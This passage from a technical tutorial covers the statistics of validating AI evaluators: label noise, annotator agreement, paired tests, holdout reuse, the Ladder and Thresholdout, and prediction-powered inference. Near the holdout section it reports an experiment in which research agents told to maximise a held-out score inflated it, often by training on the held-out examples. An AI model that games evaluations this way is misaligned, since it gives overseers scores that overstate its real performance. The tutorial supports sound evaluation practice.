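The division also widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η). At η = 20%, the developer has to measure agreement to within 3 points to estimate accuracy to within 5, which raises Hoeffding's count from 738 to 2,050. The count grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 1.6 at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 6.3 at 30%. For an evaluator that is 80% accurate, the count from the normal approximation grows faster, from 246 to 929 at η = 20%, because an observed agreement of 68% has a larger variance than one of 80%.

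The correction is accurate only if the value of η is. An observed agreement of 80% implies a true accuracy of 83% if η is 5%, 87.5% if it is 10%, and 93% if it is 15%. The developer can't determine which of these is right by collecting more comparisons with one label each.

### How often people agree with each other

Agreement between people gives an estimate of η. If two annotators make errors independently, each at rate η, they give the same label with probability (1 − η)² + η². At η = 20%, they agree on 68% of comparisons, while a perfect evaluator agrees with each of them on 80%. Agreement between people is lower than the ceiling for an evaluator because it is affected by two people's errors instead of one person's.

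A perfect evaluator can match the labels more often than annotators agree with each other, but researchers often treat annotator agreement as the ceiling. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) proposed that it approximates an upper bound for a classifier. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts choose the better of two long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, which the researchers call a practical upper bound. If the experts err independently and at the same rate, that rate (η) is 17.3%, so a perfect evaluator would match one expert's label 82.7% of the time. It would match the majority label of three experts, which Lv and colleagues use, 92% of the time.

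The ceiling could also be as low as 71.4%. Suppose experts are unanimous on 43% of the pairs and evenly split on the rest. They would still agree 71.4% of the time, but no evaluator could do better than that, because nothing predicts an even split. For the general case, let d measure how lopsided opinion is on a pair, from 0 for an even split to 1 for unanimity. Two people agree on that pair with probability (1 + d²)/2, and the best possible evaluator matches one of them with probability (1 + d)/2. If A is the average agreement between people, the ceiling against a single label therefore lies somewhere between

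A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

Measured agreement varies widely with the task. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI agents on professional tasks, raters almost always agreed on whether an output met explicit pass-or-fail criteria. In *GDPval* (2025), experts compared work from their own occupation. *TaP* (2025) sampled 300 pairs of responses from language models. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) had four people grade 168 images on a short scale.

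| Judgement | Agreement between people | Agreement of the evaluator with people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pass-or-fail criteria | 99.8% | 96.2% | *MKA* |
| Preference between work products | 71% | 66% | *GDPval* |
| Preference between model responses | nearly 80% | up to 90.3% | *TaP* |
| Image grades, exact match | 57.6% | 67.9%, with the majority grade | *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* |

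In the last two rows, evaluators agree with people more than people agree with each other, so human agreement is not an upper limit on evaluator agreement. In the image study, this is partly because the judge was compared with the majority grade, which contains less individual error than one person's grade. When compared with each annotator separately, the judge agreed about as well as another human did.

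A small difference in agreement can also correspond to a larger difference in accuracy. In *GDPval*, the automated grader's agreement with experts is 5 percentage points lower than the experts' agreement with each other. If each judgement were a choice between two options and errors were independent, a typical expert would be 82% accurate and the grader 75%, a gap of 7 points.

Agreement between people, like an evaluator's accuracy, depends on how the researchers chose the pairs. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, which lowers agreement. Zhang and colleagues note that the published version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with high disagreement, so people agree more often on it than on the raw data.

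### More comparisons or more labels for each

A developer with noisy labels can buy labels for new comparisons, or buy extra labels for existing ones and take a majority vote. With η at 20%, the probability that at least two of three independent labels are wrong, making the majority wrong, is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. The table gives the number of labels each option needs to measure true accuracy to within 5 points, using Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 5%.

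| Labels per comparison | Error of the majority label | Comparisons | Total labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2,050 | 2,050 |
| 3 | 10.4% | 1,177 | 3,531 |
| 5 | 5.8% | 944 | 4,720 |

Collecting three labels per comparison takes 4.8 times as many labels as the 738 needed without label errors, while collecting one takes 2.8 times as many. Single labels need fewer labels in total whatever the value of η. A majority vote of three multiplies the factor 1 − 2η by 1 + 2η(1 − η), which is never more than 1.5, so the number of comparisons falls by a factor of at most 2.25 while the number of labels per comparison triples. The table assumes that annotators err equally often on every pair. If their mistakes cluster on a few hard pairs, voting removes fewer of them and helps less than the table shows.

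Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a similar result for choosing the better of two classifiers. With a large enough label budget, one label per item gives the best chance of choosing correctly. Their proof doesn't cover small budgets, but they checked nearly five billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception.

They list expensive new items as one case in which the advice to collect single labels can fail. At η = 20%, three labels per comparison become cheaper overall once producing a new comparison costs more than 1.7 times as much as labelling it. This could happen if each response comes from a long run by an AI agent and a person can judge it in a minute. In *GDPval*, an expert took over an hour on average to grade a comparison, which favours single labels unless the work costs even more to produce.

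The advice can also fail if the developer wants to know an evaluator's exact accuracy, not just which of two evaluators is better. Random label errors pull both scores towards 50% by the same formula, so the better evaluator still scores higher on average without any correction. Calculating an exact accuracy requires η, and estimating η requires repeat labels, though not for every comparison. Adding a second label to 400 of the 2,050 comparisons brings the total to 2,450 labels, far fewer than 3,531, and is enough to estimate η to within about 4 points. For an evaluator that is 80% accurate, a 4-point error in η shifts the corrected accuracy by about 4 points, so a developer who needs the full 5-point tolerance has to repeat more than 400 labels. Dorner and Hardt also recommend multiple labels on a small initial sample, mainly to find ambiguities in the instructions.

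Experiments with other aims give different answers. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers checked descriptions of what individual neurons in an image model respond to, and one or two raters per image gave the lowest error at most budgets. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examines how many raters per item make significance tests most reliable. When the analysis tracked how each rater behaves across items, the best number rose from 9 to 20 for a dataset of toxicity ratings and from 40 to 100 for a dataset of chatbot safety ratings. Two hundred comparisons with one label each are a good way to test a two-way choice, but they would be a poor way to study how opinion varies.

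### Biases that the evaluator and the annotators share

The correction for label errors assumes that the evaluator is no more likely to be wrong when the label is wrong than when it is right. This assumption fails when the evaluator and the labellers share a bias. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists verbosity bias, where longer answers look more helpful, among the common faults of preference data. A reward model that learns from such labels can learn the bias too, and it then makes the same mistakes as the people who check it.

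If c is the share of comparisons on which both the evaluator and the label are wrong,

observed agreement = a − η + 2c.

With independent errors, c equals η(1 − a) and the earlier formula holds. Suppose instead that annotators choose the worse response in 200 of 1,000 pairs, always because it is longer. The evaluator makes 100 of the same mistakes and 100 others, so its true accuracy is 80%. It also agrees with the labels on 80% of pairs: 700 where both are right and 100 where both are wrong. Correcting for η = 20% gives an estimated true accuracy of 100%. A perfect evaluator would also agree with the labels 80% of the time, so the agreement rate doesn't distinguish the two. An evaluator that made the same 200 mistakes as the annotators and no others would score 100%, higher than the perfect one.

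Collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong answer more precise. Collecting more labels per comparison doesn't help either if the annotators share the taste, because the majority vote will reflect it. The extra labels can even hide the problem. If every annotator prefers the longer response in those 200 pairs, they agree perfectly, and a developer who estimates η from their disagreements gets zero.

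Selecting annotators for consistency may have the same effect. According to *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), one of OpenAI's four criteria for choosing data labellers was agreement with its researchers. This screens out careless people, but it can also screen out people who would notice a bias the researchers have.

A shared bias could also explain part of the 90.3% agreement in *TaP*. If people agree with each other 80% of the time and err independently at equal rates, a perfect evaluator should match any one of them about 89% of the time. The reported figure is only slightly higher and is the best of several pairings on 300 comparisons, so luck or one unusually careful annotator could also explain the difference. The language models in that study agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, but that doesn't show that their judgments are good. Kim notes more generally that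 high agreement does not establish that a judge and the human raters are assessing the same thing.

To detect a shared bias, the developer needs evidence unaffected by that bias. For factual questions, they can use pairs with independently verified answers. For a preference for longer responses, the textbook recommends length-controlled evaluation, for example on pairs whose responses are about equally long. If the evaluator agrees with the labels much less often on those pairs than on the rest, length probably accounts for part of its overall score, though pairs of equal length may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

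## Comparing evaluators and reusing the same labels

A developer often has more than one evaluator to test, such as two reward models to choose between or successive versions of a judge prompt that is rewritten whenever it scores poorly. The sample sizes for one fixed evaluator don't apply to these cases. Testing two evaluators against each other on the same comparisons can take far fewer labels than measuring each on its own. Testing an evaluator that is rewritten in response to its scores can take far more labels than testing a fixed one.

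### Two evaluators on the same comparisons

Suppose a reward model and a language-model judge each choose between the two responses in the same 1,000 labelled comparisons. Only the reward model is right on 60 of them, and only the judge is right on 40. On the other 900, both are right or both are wrong, so those comparisons don't affect the difference in accuracy. The reward model's accuracy is therefore 2 percentage points higher.

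McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 100 comparisons on which the evaluators differ. If the two are equally accurate, each of these comparisons is equally likely to favour either one. A split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 would then have a probability of 5.7%, so the difference just misses significance at the 5% level.

Connor's formula of 1987 gives the sample size for this test. Write q for the share of comparisons on which the evaluators differ and d for the true difference in accuracy. For 80% power in a two-sided 5% test,

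n = [ (1.960·√q + 0.842·√(q − d²)) / d ]².

| Evaluators differ on | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of comparisons | 979 | 155 |
| 10% | 1,960 | 312 |
| 20% | 3,923 | 626 |
| 32% | 6,277 | 1,003 |

If the developer tests each evaluator on a separate sample, detecting a 2-point difference between evaluators that are about 80% accurate takes 6,280 comparisons per evaluator, or 12,560 labels in all. The last row of the table shows almost the same number of comparisons as each evaluator needs here, because two evaluators with 80% accuracy and unrelated errors differ on 32% of comparisons. In that case, testing both on the same comparisons saves only the second set of labels. It saves more when the evaluators make the same mistakes.

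*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) measured this saving on 40 pairs of language models from a public leaderboard. The formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired formula. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 differences were too small for the leaderboard to detect with 80% power. Kotawala also warns that some standard calculators return the sample size for each of two separate groups, so a user who multiplies that number by one minus the correlation gets about half the correct answer. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, this mistake gives 515 questions instead of 1,028.

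Two leaderboards of the same size can thus differ in how small a difference they can detect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of selecting video frames on 200 questions. The methods differed on 35 questions, and at that rate the test can reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more. In *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of 322 items, the five best fine-tuned systems differ on an average of 3.6% of items. With a stricter 1% test, the benchmark can detect differences of 3.6 points or more among these systems, but the largest gap between any two is 2.8 points.

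The two best evaluators on LegalRewardBench are 1.84 points apart. If each pair counts as either right or wrong, the benchmark's 1,331 pairs are enough to detect that difference only if the evaluators disagree on fewer than about 6% of them. If they disagree on 10%, detecting the difference takes about 2,320 pairs.

When a comparison has only two responses, evaluators that are both wrong have picked the same one. A developer can therefore find the informative comparisons without labels, by running both evaluators and noting where their choices differ. If they differ on 10% of comparisons, people would have to label only about 196 of the 1,960 comparisons to test for a 2-point difference in accuracy. Those labels don't show how accurate either evaluator is overall. If a random 20% of labels are wrong, a true difference of 2 points is measured as 1.2, and the number of comparisons needed rises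 from 1,960 to about 5,450.

A developer who wants to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one needs an equivalence test, because a McNemar test that finds no difference does not establish that the two are equally accurate. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies an equivalence test to compressed models. The cheap judge passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies entirely within a margin, such as 2 percentage points either way. With that margin, if the judges are equally accurate and differ on 10% of comparisons, the developer needs about 2,140 labelled comparisons for 80% power.

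### Choosing the best of several candidates

Now suppose the developer writes k judge prompts before seeing any held-out result, scores all of them on the same n comparisons and keeps the best. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that one particular prompt's measured accuracy is off by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). The chance that at least one of the k is off by that much can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances, which is 2k·e^(−2nε²). This step is the *union bound*. Setting the sum equal to δ gives

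n ≥ ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²).

For a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%, one candidate needs 738 comparisons, 100 candidates need 1,659 and a million need 3,501. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds about 460 comparisons. The bound doesn't require the candidates to be independent, so it holds for 100 versions of the same prompt, although it then overstates how many comparisons are needed.

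Because every measured accuracy is within ε of the truth, the winner's is too. But the winner may not be the best candidate, because its measured accuracy could be 5 points too high and the best candidate's 5 points too low. The guarantee with 1,659 comparisons is therefore that the developer loses at most 10 points of accuracy by choosing the wrong one.

The winner's measured accuracy is also too high on average. Each measured accuracy is the true accuracy plus some luck, and picking the highest favours candidates with good luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that the chosen model's test error will underestimate its true error, "sometimes substantially".

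If 100 prompts all have a true accuracy of exactly 80% and their errors are unrelated, the best of them scores about 83.2% on 1,000 comparisons. Versions of one prompt make many of the same errors, which reduces this overestimate. If any two of the prompts differ on 10% of comparisons, the winner scores about 81.8%. With the same 10% difference, the winner scores about 86% on 90 comparisons, the most that Husain and Shankar's rule of thumb leaves for a final test. The overestimate nearly disappears when one prompt is so much better than the rest that it would win on almost any sample.

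To correct for this, the developer can either widen the winner's interval with the union bound or measure the winner again on comparisons that weren't used to choose it. With 100 candidates and 1,000 comparisons, the union bound increases the margin from 4.3 to 6.4 points.

### How scores alone can leak the labels

The union bound requires a list of candidates that doesn't depend on the held-out labels. This condition fails when a developer uses a score to rewrite the prompt and tests again on the same comparisons, because the new prompt depends on their labels.

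Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go with an attack on a competition leaderboard. The attacker never sees a label or even looks at a prompt. With 1,000 held-out comparisons, it would work like this:

1. Toss a coin for every comparison to pick a response, and submit the list of picks for scoring. Do this 400 times. The scores scatter around 50%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.
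2. Keep the roughly 200 lists that scored above 50%. On average they match 51.3% of the labels.
3. For each comparison, choose the response that most of the kept lists chose, and submit the result.

The final list matches about 64% of the held-out labels because each kept list has a 51.3% chance of matching any one of them, and a majority of 200 such votes is right that often. On new comparisons, tossing coins and taking majorities in the same way is right half the time. For 401 lists chosen in advance, the union bound would have guaranteed, with 95% probability, that every score was within 7 points of the truth. The final list's score is 14 points off because the attacker built that list from the other 400 scores.

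Blum and Hardt prove that the error from this attack grows in proportion to √(k/n), while the error for candidates chosen in advance grows only with √(ln(k)/n). A developer follows similar steps when they try hundreds of small edits to a prompt, keep the ones that raise the score and combine them, though real edits may also improve the judge.

An analyst can cause the same problem by accident. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 features of random noise and a label set by a coin toss. The simulated analyst kept the features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 with the strongest correlations. The classifier's measured accuracy on the held-out set was more than 63%, although its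 true accuracy was 50%.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Both papers propose ways to limit what each score reveals. Dwork and colleagues put an algorithm called Thresholdout between the developer and the held-out set. It compares each submitted evaluator's accuracy on the training comparisons with its accuracy on the held-out ones. If the two are close, Thresholdout returns the training accuracy, so the developer learns only that they are close. If they are far apart, it returns the held-out accuracy with random noise added and deducts one from a budget B. It also adds noise to the threshold for "close", and it stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

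The noise makes the algorithm *differentially private*, which means that changing any single held-out comparison barely alters the probability of any answer. The developer therefore can't learn enough about individual comparisons to fit them. With probability at least 1 − δ, all answers to k submissions are within ε of the population accuracy, as long as fewer than B of the submissions have overfitted the training data. The number of comparisons this takes is of the order of

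(ln(k/δ) / ε²) · min{ B, √( B·ln(ln(k/δ)/ε) ) }.

The first factor is roughly the number of comparisons needed for k candidates chosen in advance. The second accounts for adaptivity and depends on the number of overfitted submissions, hardly at all on the total. This suits prompted judges better than reward models. The reward model in the running example errs twice as often on held-out comparisons as on training ones, so every checkpoint like it would use up some of the budget. The developer can avoid this by giving Thresholdout a separate set of tuning comparisons instead of the training set.

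The Ladder, from Blum and Hardt, gives a weaker guarantee that is still enough for a leaderboard. It releases a new rounded score only if the submission beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η, and otherwise repeats the old best score. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the best score can rise by η only about 1/η times, which limits the number of different sequences of answers a developer could see. Each sequence leads to one next submission, so the set of possible submissions is limited and fixed in advance, and the union bound applies to it. The error of the best score on the leaderboard is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). The guarantee doesn't cover submissions that don't improve on the best score.

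In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) reduce the feedback further, to one bit ("improved" or "not improved"), and stop after a set number of improvements. The table applies the stated guarantees to 100 attempts, with a tolerance of 5 points and a failure probability of 5%.

| Procedure | Held-out comparisons |
|---|---|
| 100 candidates chosen in advance | 1,659 |
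| One-bit Ladder, at most 7 improvements | 5,295 |
| A new held-out set for every attempt | 165,900 |
| Original Ladder | about 283,000 |
| Thresholdout with a budget of 1 | about 5.5 million |

At this scale, the two methods from 2015 need more labels than collecting a new held-out set for each attempt. The Ladder's label count grows slowly with the number of attempts, so by 200 attempts the Ladder needs fewer labels than new sets would, but few developers have 300,000 labelled comparisons.

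These are worst-case guarantees, and both methods did well in experiments with far less data than the guarantees require. Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in the random-feature simulation with 10,000 held-out examples, using settings looser than the proof requires. With 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias under the random-guessing attack. Neither method protects a held-out set when several teams query it separately and then discuss the results. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of samples the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds.

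### What reuse did in practice

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both by repeating the original collection process. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. The newest models led older ones by more on the new images than on the old. The best CIFAR-10 model, for example, led an older one by 5.4 points on the old images and by 10.6 on the new ones. Overfitting to the old test sets should have shrunk these leads, and Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

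Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), compared public and private scores in 120 Kaggle competitions. Participants could see their public scores throughout but learned their private scores only at the end. Among the top submissions, any overfitting usually accounted for less than 1 percentage point of accuracy. The exceptions included a competition with a public test set of 90 examples and one whose data came from only seven people.

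Blum and Hardt offer a possible explanation. A researcher who uses the held-out set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best is, in effect, running the Ladder.

Most of this history concerns large test sets. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) puts the usual size in machine learning at ten thousand examples or more, whereas evaluators are often tested on a thousand comparisons or fewer. One of the exceptions on Kaggle had a test set of 90 examples. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found some overfitting in about 40% of the hyperparameter searches it analysed.

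In more recent work, Bertran and colleagues had research agents based on Claude Opus improve models on eight tasks. In one, the agents trained a reward model on 160,000 preference comparisons and could see only its score on 5,000 others. The agents ran for up to several hundred iterations per task, and on all eight tasks the scores they saw stayed close to the scores on a second held-out set, which were hidden from them. One-bit feedback worked at least as well as full scores. A fresh agent given only the training data and a 32-token description of the strategy matched the original result in 38 of 41 cases, which suggests that the strategies contained little information about the particular held-out examples.

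The researchers then gave agents the held-out examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score on those examples was more than 10% better than on the unseen set, often because the agent had trained on them. Pasting held-out mistakes into a judge prompt is closer to this experiment than to the first. It is easy to do by accident because, as *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* notes, tools for building judges rarely separate the comparisons used to adjust a judge from those used to validate it.

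### Splitting the labels

A developer can avoid most of these problems by randomly dividing the labelled comparisons into three sets before anyone looks at them. Comparisons with identical or nearly identical prompts should go in the same set.

The developer can use the *tuning set* without restriction, including reading the evaluator's mistakes on it, copying examples into the judge prompt and rescoring as often as they like. Its scores carry no simple guarantee, though there are bounds for prompts chosen on training data. The developer uses the *selection set* to choose among a short list of finished candidates, and sees the scores but not the individual mistakes. The developer then measures the chosen evaluator on the *final test set*.

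It is best to size the final test first, because the published claim depends on it. A tolerance of 5 points requires 738 comparisons. The selection set can be smaller, because an unlucky choice of evaluator loses some accuracy but doesn't invalidate the final measurement. If candidates differ on 10% of comparisons, 312 are enough to detect a 5-point difference between two of them. With 1,500 labels, these two sets leave 450 for tuning.

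Before the final test, the developer settles everything that affects the verdicts, including the model version, the prompt, the order of the responses and the rule for ties. If the evaluator fails and the developer revises it after reading its mistakes, the next version needs to be tested on new labels.

Planning for several attempts in advance takes fewer labels. Someone other than the developer holds the labels and answers only "pass" or "fail", and testing ends at the first pass. A developer who reaches the fifth attempt can only have received four fails, so the held-out labels can't influence the design of the fifth evaluator. The union bound therefore applies with k = 5, and 1,060 comparisons cover all five attempts at the same tolerance and failure probability. For the earlier case of an 85% accurate evaluator that has to clear an 80% bar, dividing the 5% significance level equally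 among five attempts raises the number of comparisons needed from 368 to 607.

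## Getting more from a small labelled set

The sample sizes so far are for measuring the evaluator itself, but a developer usually wants an evaluator in order to measure a policy, for example to estimate what share of its answers people would accept. Suppose a policy has written 10,000 answers, a language-model judge has marked each one acceptable or unacceptable, and people have time to label 200. The human labels give an unbiased but imprecise estimate of that share. Averaging the judge's 10,000 verdicts gives a precise estimate, but it includes the judge's bias.

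The bias can be large enough to reverse a ranking. If a judge is right on 80% of a set of two-choice questions, a model that is right on those and on another 5% of the set matches the judge's answers 95% of the time. A perfect model matches them only 80% of the time, so it scores lower. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that this reversal happens on two-choice questions whenever the models are right wherever the judge is. They also used Llama 3 70B, which has 79% accuracy on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, to judge the ten best models on that exam, and the ranking changed considerably.

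### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the judge's average and subtracts the judge's mean error, which the developer measures on a random labelled subset. Write g for the judge's verdict on an answer and h for the human verdict, each 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. The judge has scored all N answers and people have labelled n of them. Then

estimate = (average of g over the N − n unlabelled answers) − (average of g − h over the n labelled answers).

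In the example, the judge approves 70% of the 9,800 unlabelled answers. Among the 200 labelled ones it approves 142 and people approve 120, so it is too generous by 11 points and the estimate is 59%. This estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample. Its variance is

Var(g)/(N − n) + Var(g − h)/n.

With thousands of scored answers, the first term is tiny. The second is small if the judge's errors vary less than the human verdicts. Suppose the judge approves 30 labelled answers that people reject, and rejects 8 that people approve. The variance of g − h is then 0.178, compared with 0.24 for the human verdicts, so the 95% margin is 5.9 points instead of 6.8 with the labels alone.

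A weak judge makes the margin wider. According to *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the predictions help only if they are wrong less than 25% of the time when half of the true verdicts are positive, or less than about 9.5% when only 10% are positive.

Giving the judge a weight, λ, avoids this:

estimate = (average of h over the labelled answers) + λ × (average of g over the unlabelled answers − average of g over the labelled answers).

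A weight of 1 gives the first formula, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. The best value is (1 − n/N)·Cov(g, h)/Var(g), which is 0.64 here. The judge approved 71% of the labelled answers and 70% of the rest, which suggests that the labelled sample was slightly better than average. The weighted estimate is therefore 60% − 0.64 × 1 point = 59.4%, with a margin of 5.4 points. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, and that a suitable weight gives it a variance no higher than that of an estimate from the human labels alone. In practice the developer has to estimate the weight from the labels, which is unreliable if there are only a few.

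### How many labels the judge saves

Kim reaches a sample-size formula through a *doubly robust* estimator, which comes from statistical work on missing data. It begins by predicting the human verdict on every answer from the judge's verdict. In the example, people accepted 112 of the 142 labelled answers that the judge approved (79%) and 8 of the 58 it rejected (14%), so the prediction, m, is 0.79 or 0.14. The estimator then corrects these predictions with the labels:

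estimate = average over all N answers of [ m + (d/π)·(h − m) ].

Here d is 1 for a labelled answer and 0 for an unlabelled one, and π is the answer's chance of being selected for labelling. A labelled answer that had a 1 in 50 chance counts 50 times, because it represents 50 answers. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is valid if either the predictions or the selection chances are right. The developer sets the selection chances, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but do not bias it. With equal chances for all answers, the estimate in the example is again 59.4%.

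Let n* be the number of labels the developer would need without a judge, and ρ the correlation between the human verdicts and the predictions. Kim's formula sets the variance of the estimator equal to the variance from n* human labels:

1/n* = (1/N)·[ 1 + (N/n − 1)(1 − ρ²) ], which gives n = N(1 − ρ²) / (N/n* − ρ²).

In Kim's example, the goal is to match the precision of n = 200 human labels, and the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels is ρ² = 0.70. If the judge scores 2,000 outputs, people need to label 65 of them. Having the judge score more outputs can't reduce the number of human labels needed below n(1 − ρ²) = 60, because only human labels can measure the judge's errors.

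The table applies the formula to the same target. The second column converts ρ² into agreement on yes-or-no verdicts, assuming that half of the answers are acceptable and that the judge wrongly accepts answers as often as it wrongly rejects them.

| Squared correlation | Agreement with people | Labels, 400 outputs scored | Labels, 2,000 outputs scored | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 72% | 178 | 164 | 160 |
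| 0.5 | 85% | 134 | 106 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 92% | 93 | 65 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 37 | 22 | 20 |

A judge has to be very good to remove the need for most of the labels. The judge in the running example agrees with people on 81% of the labelled answers, which corresponds to a squared correlation of 0.36. With that judge, 200 labels are as useful as about 311 labels without it.

The developer has to guess ρ² before collecting the labels. If they plan for 0.70 and the true value is 0.50, the 65 labels are equivalent to 126 labels instead of 200. A small pilot study gives only a rough estimate of ρ². With 30 labelled outputs and roughly normal scores, a measured value of 0.70 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.47 to 0.85. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The formula also treats human ratings as correct, so the developer has to allow for label noise separately.

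### Stratified sampling

A judge may predict people's judgements well on some kinds of output and badly on others. The developer can sort the outputs into groups, called strata, and label a larger share of the outputs in groups where the judge is less reliable. In Kim's example there are two strata of 500 outputs each, with squared correlations of 0.8 and 0.3, and the target is again the precision that 200 labels would give. The design with the fewest labels uses 94, with 33 from the first stratum and 61 from the second.

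By the same formula, labelling both strata at the same rate takes 102 labels, so stratifying saves about 8%. A poor allocation adds far more labels than a good one saves. For example, reaching the same target with 150 outputs from the first stratum and 45 from the second takes 195 labels. In Kim's other calculations, the saving reaches 12.9% when the squared correlations are 0.8 and 0.1, and is just over 2% when they are 0.6 and 0.3.

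The savings can be much larger for rare failures. Suppose a judge flags 200 of 10,000 answers as dangerous. Of those 200, 100 are dangerous, and so are 20 of the 9,800 it passed, so the true rate is 1.2%. A random sample of 400 would contain about five dangerous answers, and the estimated rate would have a standard error of 0.54 percentage points.

The best split gives each stratum labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its verdicts. That product is 200 × 0.5 = 100 for the flagged answers and 9,800 × 0.045 = 442 for the rest, so 74 of the 400 labels go to flagged answers and 326 to the others. The developer multiplies the failure rate found in each stratum by the stratum's size and adds the results. The standard error falls to 0.27 points. Simple random sampling would need about four times as many labels to match it.

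Most of the labels still go to answers that the judge passed, where the estimate is weakest. About half the time, those 326 labels will include no dangerous answers. The estimate is then about 1.0%, and the standard error computed from the data includes no uncertainty about how many failures the judge missed. By the zero-failure calculation for a fixed evaluator, up to 90 dangerous answers could remain among the 9,800 at 95% confidence, almost as many as the judge caught. Stratifying gives a better estimate of the rate, but showing that the judge misses very little still takes hundreds or thousands of labels on answers it passed.

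### The factor-of-two limit

With unlimited judge scores, n human labels give at most the precision of n/(1 − ρ²) human labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased method that uses only the verdicts and ignores the content of the prompts does better than weighted PPI. They also prove that if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, then ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

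If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a judge gives the wrong verdict on 100, the judge is most useful when it catches all 100 of the model's mistakes. Its 100 errors are then all false alarms, so only half of the answers it rejects are wrong. The squared correlation between its verdicts and the truth is 0.44, which makes 100 human labels as informative as 180 would be without the judge. The correlation is lower if some of the judge's errors are missed mistakes instead. High agreement doesn't guarantee any gain. A judge that approves a random 90% of this model's answers agrees with the truth 82% of the time, and its approval rate matches the model's accuracy, but it doesn't reduce the number of human labels needed.

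The limit also applies to measuring an evaluator's own accuracy. A developer could have a second judge label comparisons and correct its labels with a human-labelled subset. If the evaluator is 80% accurate, measuring its accuracy to within 5 points from human labels alone takes 246 labels by the normal approximation. If the second judge is also at most 80% accurate, the developer still needs at least 123 human labels. The limit loosens as the judge improves, and a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the evaluator can reduce the number of human labels by up to a factor of four.

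In experiments, the gains were usually smaller than the limit allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain from the correlations they observed on MMLU, using GPT-4, a Claude Sonnet model and Llama 3 70B as judges. The gain stayed below a factor of two except when the strongest judges scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbot answers, the gain from using GPT-4 as a judge never reached two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts increased the gain on MMLU, but it stayed below two for models about as good as the judge or better. These models are old, but the proof depends only on whether the judge is more accurate than the model it scores, not on how capable either is.

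A developer can avoid the limit when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, when there is enough data to train a specialised evaluator, or when a strong judge assesses a cheap, weak model. Stratifying could also help, but in Dorner and colleagues' tests on strong models, adding prediction-powered inference (PPI) to stratified sampling rarely improved on stratified sampling alone by more than a factor of two.

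### Correcting with sensitivity and specificity

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* uses the human labels differently, following a method that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The labels estimate the judge's sensitivity, q₁, and specificity, q₀, here the shares of acceptable answers it approves and of unacceptable answers it rejects. If the true share of acceptable answers is θ, the judge approves a share p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ). Solving for θ gives

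θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The judge in the running example approved 112 of the 120 labelled answers that people accepted, so q₁ is 93.3%. It rejected 50 of the 80 that people rejected, so q₀ is 62.5%. With p at 70%, the corrected estimate is 58.2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) adds the condition that the judge must approve acceptable answers more often than unacceptable ones, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative.

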